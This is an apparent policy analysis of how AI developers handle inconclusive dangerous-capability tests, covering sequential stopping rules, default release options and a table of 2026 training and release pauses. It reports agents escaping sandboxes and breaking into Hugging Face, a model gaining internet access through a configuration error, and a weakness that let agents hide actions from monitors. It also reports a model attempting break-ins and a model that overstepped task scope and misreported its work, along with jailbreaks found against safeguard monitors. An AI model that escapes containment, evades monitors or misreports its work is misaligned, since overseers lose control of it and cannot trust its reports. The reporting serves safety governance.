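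The spar did not pass its stress criteria. The software divides the part into small elements and calculates the stress in each, and engineers trust the result only if it changes little as the elements get smaller. Tan had decided beforehand that the stress could change by at most 5 per cent between the medium and the fine division, but in one part of the spar it changed by 25.9 per cent. The evidence was therefore recorded as insufficient, and all four stress criteria went to an engineer for judgement. The spar passed its buckling criteria. It had to bear 1.5 times the load and could bear at least 4.8 times, a figure that changed by only about 0.1 per cent.

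Tan later looked at the same part of the spar away from its ends, where the stress had changed by only about 0.2 per cent, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. The rule had allowed for a misleading peak where the spar was clamped, but not for one where the load was applied. Tan did not change the verdict and said that a better rule should wait for a new run. The study consists of one run that Tan carried out and reviewed, so it shows that a team can follow such a rule, but not whether the rule leads to better decisions.

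AI evaluators have a similar problem when a score is still rising at the largest token budget, as it was on TLO, the simulated network attack. A model that stays under the pass mark on such a test may just need more tokens to reach it. A developer could borrow Tan's approach and accept a low score only if doubling the budget changes it by less than an amount fixed in advance. If the score changes by more, the developer should record the result as inconclusive, even though the score is on the safe side of the pass mark.

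### Paused work with no stated way back

A developer that has paused work must meet further conditions to restart, and developers have often said less about these than about the conditions that trigger a pause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed in its *Preparedness Framework* to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level so that it could work out further safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI may continue once it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

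Critics called that condition circular in August 2026. In effect, it lets OpenAI proceed when its safeguards are good enough for OpenAI to proceed. Someone still has to decide what a Critical standard requires, and if the company does so during the pause, it will be writing the standard while under pressure to meet it.

Nobody can specify safeguards in detail for abilities that no model yet has, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving the higher levels of its first policy largely undefined. A developer can still promise to publish its criteria before it judges whether it has met them.

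OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail that August. Many of the paused tasks involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI moved them to computing environments that met a new security standard. That standard includes stronger isolation for model-written code, and network controls designed to stop a single breach from opening a route to the internet. An outside engineer with access could test for both. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that this work was waiting for a tougher security standard.

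OpenAI set a much vaguer condition for its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended, and planned to gather it from smaller training runs and evaluations. It didn't say how much would be enough. According to eWeek, an OpenAI vice-president told reporters that the company's requirements vary with the level of risk. A developer could state the amount of evidence it requires in a safety case for training, a subject that OpenAI took up in September.

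Anthropic took a different position that month, saying it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It is easier to check whether a company has followed its safeguards than whether it has enough evidence, but following them gives no protection if they are too weak.

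### A higher bar for resuming

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume only when the model reaches a "safety threshold". Alaga and Schuett suggest it might make sense to set this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, with more demanding and more varied tests.

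They don't develop the reasons at length, but the release rule supplies one. Suppose L is 100, the developer started with even odds that Heron was dangerous, and Kaur's hypothetical expert team then succeeded in drawing out the ability. The odds of danger are now nine to one, so the developer needs 1,351 clean answers instead of the 915 that would have been enough before the failure. It hasn't become more cautious. It has more bad news to outweigh. (If it has retrained Heron since, the old failure counts for less, and so do Heron's old favourable results.)

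A gap between the two bars also prevents a model from switching back and forth between passing and failing. With a single pass mark of 50 per cent, a model whose true rate was 50 per cent would pass about half the time, and the developer would stop and restart work because of chance. Varied tests also help because the developer may train a model on problems like those it failed, so passing the same test again would prove little.

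The disadvantage is that a model can fall between the two bars, where its results would neither trigger a pause nor end one. A higher bar therefore makes a limit on testing more important. Alaga and Schuett also leave open what would count as adequate precautions. They expect this to depend on the case and require discretion, so they specify only where the second bar should be relative to the first.

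They list several parties that could decide when work may resume, including each developer, all the developers together, an outside auditor or a regulator. A joint decision could break competition law. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that a coordinated pause would automatically be illegal if a US court treated it as a restriction on output. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

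### Wald's sequential test

Developers can deal with some inconclusive results by fixing a stopping rule before testing starts. This approach works best for counting harmful outputs, where each new prompt adds a known amount of evidence. In the standard method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the tester updates the likelihood ratio after every answer and stops as soon as it reaches an upper or lower limit.

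Suppose a harm rate of 1 per cent is unacceptable and 0.5 per cent is acceptable, and Heron's developer will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of each error. Wald's limits for the likelihood ratio are then 19 (0.95/0.05) and 1/19 (0.05/0.95). The developer holds Heron back if the ratio reaches 19 and clears it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

The ratio starts at 1. A clean answer multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, which reduces it by about half of 1 per cent. A harmful output multiplies it by 0.01/0.005, so it doubles. With no harmful outputs, the number of clean answers needed to reach 1/19 is

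ln 19 / ln(0.995/0.99) = 2.944 / 0.00504

or 585 after rounding up. Heron's 520 clean answers are 65 short. Each harmful output adds ln 2/0.00504, or about 138, to the number of clean answers needed.

| Harmful outputs so far | Clear the model once clean answers reach | Hold it back if clean answers are no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 585 | – |
| 1 | 723 | – |
| 5 | 1,273 | 103 |
| 10 | 1,961 | 791 |
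| 20 | 3,337 | 2,167 |

Testing continues between the two figures in each row. Four or fewer harmful outputs are never enough to hold Heron back, because four doublings bring the ratio only to 16. A developer can lower the bottom limit to the stricter ratio of 0.01, which the release rule required for an L of 100, but then needs 915 clean answers.

A fixed-length test with the same two error rates as Wald's test would take about 3,100 prompts and allow up to 22 harmful outputs. Wald's test ends early in clear cases, so it takes roughly 1,700 prompts on average if Heron's true harm rate is 0.5 per cent, and 1,500 if it is 1 per cent.

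The test is also certain to end, in the sense that the probability of it going on forever is zero. Wherever the ratio stands between the limits, 1,169 clean answers in a row will bring it down to the lower limit of 1/19. A model with a harm rate of 0.5 per cent has about one chance in 350 of producing such a run in its next 1,169 answers. It has the same chance in each further set of 1,169, so the probability of never producing one shrinks towards zero as the test continues. The test usually ends much sooner, because there are many other ways to reach a limit.

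This argument assumes that the developer never runs out of prompts, that the prompts are independent, and that Heron's harm rate stays the same. It also assumes that graders can classify every answer as harmful or clean. If they can't agree on an answer, the developer has no agreed way to update the ratio. If the last 2,000 prompts are rewordings of the first 500, the developer will reach a limit without the evidence that the limit is supposed to represent.

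### Why testing also needs a maximum length

A test that is certain to end may still take longer than the developer can wait. It takes longest when the model's true harm rate lies between the two rates being tested. If Heron's true rate is 0.72 per cent, the effects of harmful and clean answers on the ratio almost exactly cancel, so the ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall. The test then takes about 2,700 prompts on average, and about one time in eight it is still running after 5,000.

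Developers can therefore add a maximum, such as 5,000 prompts, and say in advance what they will conclude if the test reaches it. If they don't clear a model that reaches the maximum, the limit can't increase false clearances, because it only removes chances to pass, but it does increase false alarms. If they clear the model whenever the ratio is below 1 at the end, some dangerous models will pass that would otherwise have failed, and developers need to recalculate both error rates.

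Other kinds of testing need limits too. Heron's developer could run its laboratory trial in at most four rounds of forty people and state beforehand whether the result will count for Heron's successor. It could give an expert team two weeks. Because reaching a limit is not itself a finding about the model, the developer also needs a default rule for each limit that sets what happens if testing ends without a verdict.

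OpenAI uses a time limit for much quicker decisions. Its monitoring system alerts staff when an AI model appears to have broken through a critical security boundary during training or testing. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's announcement gives no time limit for the pause.

A stopping rule ends testing but doesn't supply missing evidence. Staff can follow the 30-minute rule without knowing what the model was doing. Evidence can also be missing when Wald's test reaches a verdict. With a harm rate of 0.72 per cent, Heron has a roughly even chance of being cleared or held back, and a second test could easily give the opposite result. The verdict determines what the developer does next, but it provides very little evidence about which of the two rates is closer to the true rate.

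### Looking at the results too often

Checking the results after every answer is safe in Wald's test because he chose the limits to allow for constant checking, but it isn't safe with a confidence bound designed for a single check at the end.

Suppose the developer calculates the usual upper 95 per cent bound as it goes, and clears Heron the first time the bound falls below 1 per cent. The first three points at which this can happen are 299 prompts with no harmful outputs, 473 with one and 628 with two. If Heron's true harm rate is exactly 1 per cent, it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing at the first point, as the developer intended. But each later point gives it another chance, so the total chance of a false clearance rises to nearly 8 per cent by the second point and about 13 per cent by the sixth, after 1,049 prompts. With no limit on the number of prompts, the developer would eventually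 clear the model by chance.

The same thing can happen with whole studies, such as the deep dives that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can order without limit. If each study had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a developer that kept ordering studies until one was favourable would have about a 40 per cent chance of a false clearance within ten studies. To avoid this, the developer has to decide at the start how many studies to run and how to combine their results, including the unfavourable ones.

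## What is done when the tests give no clear answer

An inconclusive result delays a decision only when the developer has no default rule for handling it. Suppose Heron's sequential test reaches its maximum of 5,000 prompts without a verdict. The developer can follow its default rule if it wrote one before testing; otherwise, the decision on Heron is delayed while people argue about what to do.

When the tests are inconclusive, a developer has four main options. It can keep its current system and withhold the new model, release the new model as normal, release it with the safeguards a dangerous model would need, or release it to a limited group while gathering more evidence.

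### What each default costs

Suppose the tests leave a 10 per cent chance that Heron is dangerous, and a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives losses as multiples of one false alarm, so withholding a harmless Heron counts as 1 and releasing a dangerous one without safeguards counts as 100. Suppose also that putting safeguards on a harmless model is a twentieth as bad as withholding it, and that the limited group is 1 per cent of users, who behave like everyone else.

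| Default | Error it makes more likely | Who or what pays | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current system | False alarm | Users who go without a model that is probably harmless | 0.9 |
| Release as normal | False clearance | Anyone the model harms | 10 |
| Release with safeguards that stop 99% of the harm | Mild false alarm | Legitimate users whose requests the safeguards block | 0.15 |
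| Release with safeguards that stop 90% of the harm | Mild false alarm, and some false clearance | The same users, and people harmed when safeguards fail | 1.05 |
| Release to 1% of users | False alarm for everyone else | Users who have to wait, and anyone harmed during the trial | 0.99 |

Normal release is by far the worst choice here, because a 10 per cent chance of danger is well above the release rule's limit of about 1 per cent. Releasing with safeguards is the best choice if the safeguards stop at least about 91 per cent of the harm. Otherwise, the developer does better to withhold the model.

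### Keeping the current system

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes keeping the current system as the default for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. The operator freezes each proposed update and tests it on fresh tasks. The update must improve at least one chosen measure by a minimum amount and must not reduce any protected ability by more than a set tolerance. Both conditions apply to the lower confidence bound, not the average. If the minimum gain is 5 points and an update scores 12 points better, give or take 10, the lower bound is 2, so the operator keeps the current system.

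That update is inconclusive, because the data don't show that its true gain is under 5 points. Lonkar keeps this outcome separate from rejection, which applies when an update breaks a fixed rule, such as a limit on the tools it may use, or when the evidence shows that it fails a requirement. Either way the current system stays in place, but the operator logs the two outcomes differently because they affect what it develops next and how it budgets for testing. A rejected update probably needs redesigning, while an inconclusive one may only need a larger sample. (The paper's own step-by-step algorithm returns "reject" for any failed condition, so a team that copied it exactly would lose the distinction.)

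In Lonkar's simulations, this rule never accepted a harmful update when its statistical assumptions held. With 5,000 observations in each sample, it failed to accept 24 to 47 per cent of good updates. With 20,000, it accepted them all. The range at 5,000 is odd, because the conditions differed only in how much the automated grader overrated updates, and the method corrects for that. By the paper's formulas, the rule should have missed about a third of good updates in every condition. Lonkar also stresses that the simulations involved no real agent.

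Missing a good update does little harm if the agent will soon propose another, but withholding a whole model can mean that people lose months of useful work. Keeping the current system is cautious only if it is at least as safe as its replacement. If Heron refuses dangerous requests more reliably than the older model, a developer takes a greater risk by keeping the older one.

### Releasing to a limited group

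Lonkar also describes a limited trial, which software engineers call a canary release. The operator restricts how many requests the updated agent handles, who can use it and which tools it can reach. The operator also sets the conditions for stopping in advance, gives someone the authority to stop the trial, and doesn't let the agent change itself during it. If the trial goes badly, the operator restores the old version, although this can't undo what the agent has already done in other systems.

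In Lonkar's scheme, an update enters a limited release only after passing its tests. A developer that defaults to a limited release when test results are inconclusive starts with weaker evidence, so it needs tighter limits.

The choice of users also matters in a limited release. In the Heron example, releasing the model to a random 1 per cent of users is slightly worse than withholding it, unless the trial produces useful evidence. Without that evidence, the limited release is better only if the chosen users would cause less than about one-eleventh as much harm as ordinary ones. Vetting might achieve that, but it also makes the trial less informative. A thousand vetted biologists could find out how often Heron makes mistakes or blocks legitimate work, but their good behaviour would be very little evidence about what a malicious novice could do with it.

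### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models with the safeguards a dangerous model would need, without finding that the models were dangerous. They call this a precautionary approach.

Anthropic applied a default rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It explained at the time that its policy required stronger protections if a model reached the capability threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

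Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently from any model they had tested. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections, though it did rule out the need for the next level up.

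The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a system's safeguards, and offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of the blocking. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as the weights before anyone notices.

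Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections in place. It could do this because it had started preparing after launching 3.7 Sonnet, when it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests had shown a need. If it had waited for Opus 4's test results before building the classifiers, the same default rule would have delayed the release.

Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later, it still described its evidence on biological weapons as a "zone of ambiguity".

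### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system had reached the High level in biology, but the company treated it as High anyway.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could push a model over it. This is a good argument against waiting for a decisive test. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and each trial can detect only a 20-point rise over the previous model. Every trial will be inconclusive, even though the ten models together raise the chance of success by 20 points.

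The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. Testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. But other experts found that it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI also ran a study in which people without biosafety training answered questions about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. On abrin, they scored 50.5 per cent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 per cent without it. On anthrax, they scored 36.9 per cent with it and 37.8 per cent without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one. If the two groups are treated as separate, the abrin scores are compatible with a gain of up to about 15 percentage points. OpenAI later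 cites the study as demonstrating that novices could not get significant help, but the results are not strong enough to show that.

OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed biology instructions that people could use for good or harm. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a slower one checked whether an answer was safe to show. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions, and OpenAI says it patched them all. OpenAI released the system with these safeguards and used nearly the same precautionary wording for GPT-5.

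### GPT-5.3-Codex

By February 2026, OpenAI was applying the approach to cybersecurity. Its previous coding model had not reached High, but the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* predicted that a model soon would. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why OpenAI treated its next coding model as High.

OpenAI used three tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, do so consistently, and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. It regarded success on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High capability level, so failing any of them ruled that level out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to succeed on all three, and its results therefore did not settle whether it had reached High.

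The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was more capable than GPT-5.2-Codex came mainly from the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. On the consistency test, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap is about three attempts in 102. Irregular, an outside company, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed none of them.

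OpenAI released the model with training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring of conversations and accounts, and a trusted access programme for people doing defensive security work. It also sent some risky requests to a less capable model. The release combined two of the defaults, since any logged-in user could use the advanced cyber abilities at first, but heavy users had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI had not yet made the model available through its API, which lets other companies build it into their products.

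### Whether the safeguards are adequate

In all three cases, the developer could act without proving that its model was dangerous or harmless, but it still had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI paid testers to attack the monitor meant to block harmful requests and answers. In 1,375 hours, they found six universal jailbreaks. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, because it had other safeguards and would fix the weaknesses. It also took the results as evidence that getting past the monitor required a lot of effort. But the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, this jailbreak succeeded on 78 per cent of a set of prohibited requests.

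OpenAI's own testers may have been less skilled, and OpenAI noted that its better teams worked faster. An attacker who got past the monitor could still have been caught later. But OpenAI gave no figure for how much harm the safeguards together would stop, so outsiders can't tell whether they did better than withholding the model would have.

Claims about security against theft are even harder to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about that system's safety tests, says OpenAI didn't make clear whether it claimed to have the security controls required at High. It adds that such a claim would be almost impossible to disprove from outside.

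This default also becomes harder to use as models become more dangerous, because the necessary safeguards may not exist. Anthropic says it put its 2025 protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that this may not be possible at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". If a model needs that security and nobody can provide it, a developer following this default must withhold the model or change its policy.

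### The burden on legitimate users

Safeguards designed for a dangerous model also restrict legitimate users. OpenAI designed its monitors to catch most of the dangerous cases even if they also blocked some safe ones, and tested them on deliberately difficult cases. For GPT-5.3-Codex, only 24 per cent of the answers the monitor flagged were in the categories OpenAI wanted to catch. For ChatGPT agent's biology monitor, the figure was 65 per cent.

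Those figures don't apply to ordinary use, where most requests are much easier to classify. OpenAI says on its *Cyber Safety* page that it expected its measures to affect a "very small portion" of traffic. That could be true even if most of the monitor's warnings were wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. About 11 of every 12 warnings would then be false, but 99.9 per cent of harmless requests would go through.

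The burden is heavier for biologists and security researchers, whose normal work looks most like misuse. Both companies let vetted users avoid some restrictions, but this helps only people who know about the exemption and can qualify for it. False warnings also make the safeguards less effective, because OpenAI's reviewers have to sort through them to find the real attackers.

### The dispute over "precautionary" wording

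A precautionary classification lets a developer avoid saying whether its model has crossed a threshold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem about Opus 4 in a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article from the online publication Obsolete. The commenter asked how a model that had reached a level differed from one Anthropic was treating as if it had, and whether the distinction meant Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise.

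In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time it reached the third. Obsolete reported that the company released Opus 4 under the third level's protections without fully meeting that promise. Anthropic replied that a later policy had replaced the 2023 one, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete pointed out that the promise had also covered tests to give warning of that level. Its main objection was that Anthropic could change its commitments and judge its own compliance, but it gave the company credit for adding safeguards before being sure they were necessary.

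The wording caused a more serious dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI said the same day that it had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI's framework also appeared to require that a model at that level have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or sabotages their work. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

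OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust tests for it. It therefore used opposite defaults for the same model. It added safeguards when it could not rule out a dangerous level of cyber ability, but treated the lack of evidence of autonomy, which it could not measure well, as a reason not to require them. OpenAI did monitor how its staff used the model, but admitted that this monitoring could not prevent harm as it happened. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had these safeguards properly in place.

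Supporters of precautionary classification reply that developers set a safety margin so they can act before they are certain. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said the company couldn't "say for sure" that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence, and calls such precaution essential. Anthropic says that acting early gave it time to test and improve its protections before it was sure it needed them.

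This is a strong argument for adding safeguards early, but it doesn't justify leaving out the threshold's other requirements. Under Anthropic's default rule, Opus 4 needed the stronger protections whether or not it had crossed the threshold. A developer could apply the same rule to everything the threshold requires, including misalignment safeguards and plans for the next level. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving it unresolved whether a model had crossed, though it would sometimes do unnecessary work for a harmless model.

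A default for handling unclear test results, even a consistent one, applies only to the developer that adopts it. Anthropic's doubts about its own models had also weakened its argument that others should act. Its classifiers protect people from misuse of Claude, but not from misuse of an equally capable model made by a company that considers the same doubt grounds for release.

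## Whether strict gates have delayed releases

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex while still unsure how dangerous they were. Other models had to wait, and the table lists ten delays at the two companies, nine of them in 2026. It separates delays to training, internal use and release because news reports have sometimes confused them.

| Case | What the company held back | Reason | Length | What ended it |
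|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Release | Inconclusive evidence on biological weapons | Nearly a week | Tests found the model less capable than feared |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release | Adverse evidence of hacking ability | February to June | Unclear |
| OpenAI's models intended for release, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Adverse: agents broke into another company | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
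| OpenAI's largest planned run, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Too little evidence of alignment, safeguards unready | Until 28 August | New security requirements in place |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Parts of training, internal use and release | Inconclusive, later adverse; safeguards unready | 27 days from warning to first release | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Training and internal use | Adverse: an agent reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs, and training without internet access |
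| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Adverse: failed alignment tests | Open-ended | No end reported |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of pretraining | No specific finding; safeguards to improve first | At least six weeks | Planned for January |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, 2026 | General release | Safeguards unready: misuse classifiers too weak | No length given | Better classifiers |
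| One Anthropic frontier model, 2026 | Full internal use | Testing unfinished, monitoring unready | No length given | Unclear |

Four of these delays began at least partly because the developer had too little evidence. Three ended within weeks, and the fourth, Anthropic's limit on internal use, has no reported length.

The shortest delay came in February 2025, when members of Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, competitors were preparing theirs, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says Amodei told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests. After nearly a week, the team concluded the model was less capable than it had feared, and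 Anthropic released it. A week was enough because the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic could not establish that its next major model, Opus 4, was also well below the threshold, even after nine months.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had come to this view the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

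After further testing, OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI started work on its safeguards before it had decided whether they were needed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The uncertainty therefore added little time, and most of the wait seems to have been spent building and testing safeguards that the decision would have required anyway.

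OpenAI ended the delay because it judged those protections good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tested whether a model would try to break into the surrounding computer systems when its assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, the upper limit that Astra's result puts on its true rate of attempts depends on the number of tests. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so the delay lasted longer for some users.

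The release came 27 days after the first warning, but it is not publicly known how much of that was delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, though the original timing was unclear. If OpenAI had always meant to launch in late August, the finding delayed the release by about a week.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's other delays that summer followed an incident in July. Agents the company was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Astra had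 no part in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring permanently requires extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to run.

The hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run lasted longer. On 18 August, the company was waiting for more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. This explanation is more about the training environment than the model. The same announcement included good alignment results for Astra, but OpenAI did not say that they met its earlier condition. Readers can't tell whether the company got the evidence it had been waiting for or decided that a more secure environment made up for the lack of it.

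The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. It reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. The public learned of this on 23 October, 22 days after work resumed.

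During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that provided limited internet access. OpenAI made repairs, then cut the connection altogether and gave models a stored copy of web pages to practise on. This let the company resume by showing only that a model could not get out, which is narrower and easier to test than the claim that a model with internet access would behave well.

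OpenAI still could not prove this claim. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There could still be routes that take some skill to exploit, or that the monitors would notice too late. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had also found new weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

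The ban on internet access has outlasted the pause, and there is no clear standard for lifting it. OpenAI plans to keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe what those improvements would look like.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

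Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. A model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also be more likely to get past those put there deliberately, so it can improve on persistence while failing to stay within scope.

This case is sometimes cited alongside Astra's August delay, which had a different cause. In August, OpenAI did not know whether its model was over a threshold. In September, its tests showed that the model's behaviour did not meet the required standard. Accepting weaker evidence would not have changed that result, so the model would have passed only if OpenAI had lowered the standard for behaviour.

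### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei announced several delays at once in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", and some reports treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release. An Associated Press story carried by the television station WPXI instead applies the six weeks to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, also treats the release pause and the pretraining delay as separate decisions.

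The passage Johnson quotes from the essay supports the second reading. Amodei writes that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. He gives no end date. He adds that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

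The reasons for these delays also differ. Anthropic had evidence that its classifiers were too weak. Amodei said the company made the change to pretraining because it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, not because of any specific incident or concern. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

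Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR gives this view some support, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay would lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. But research continues while pretraining is on hold, so the real loss is probably smaller.

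Critics doubt that Anthropic lost much by the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the pause in general release must have begun after those launches or excluded them. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only eleven days, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay because, as the post acknowledges, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

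The critic also asks how anyone outside the company could know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and they won't see the day on which pretraining starts. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed that the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. The best independent support for this claim is securities law, which makes a false statement in a prospectus legally risky, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei announced it.

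### How many delays came from a gate

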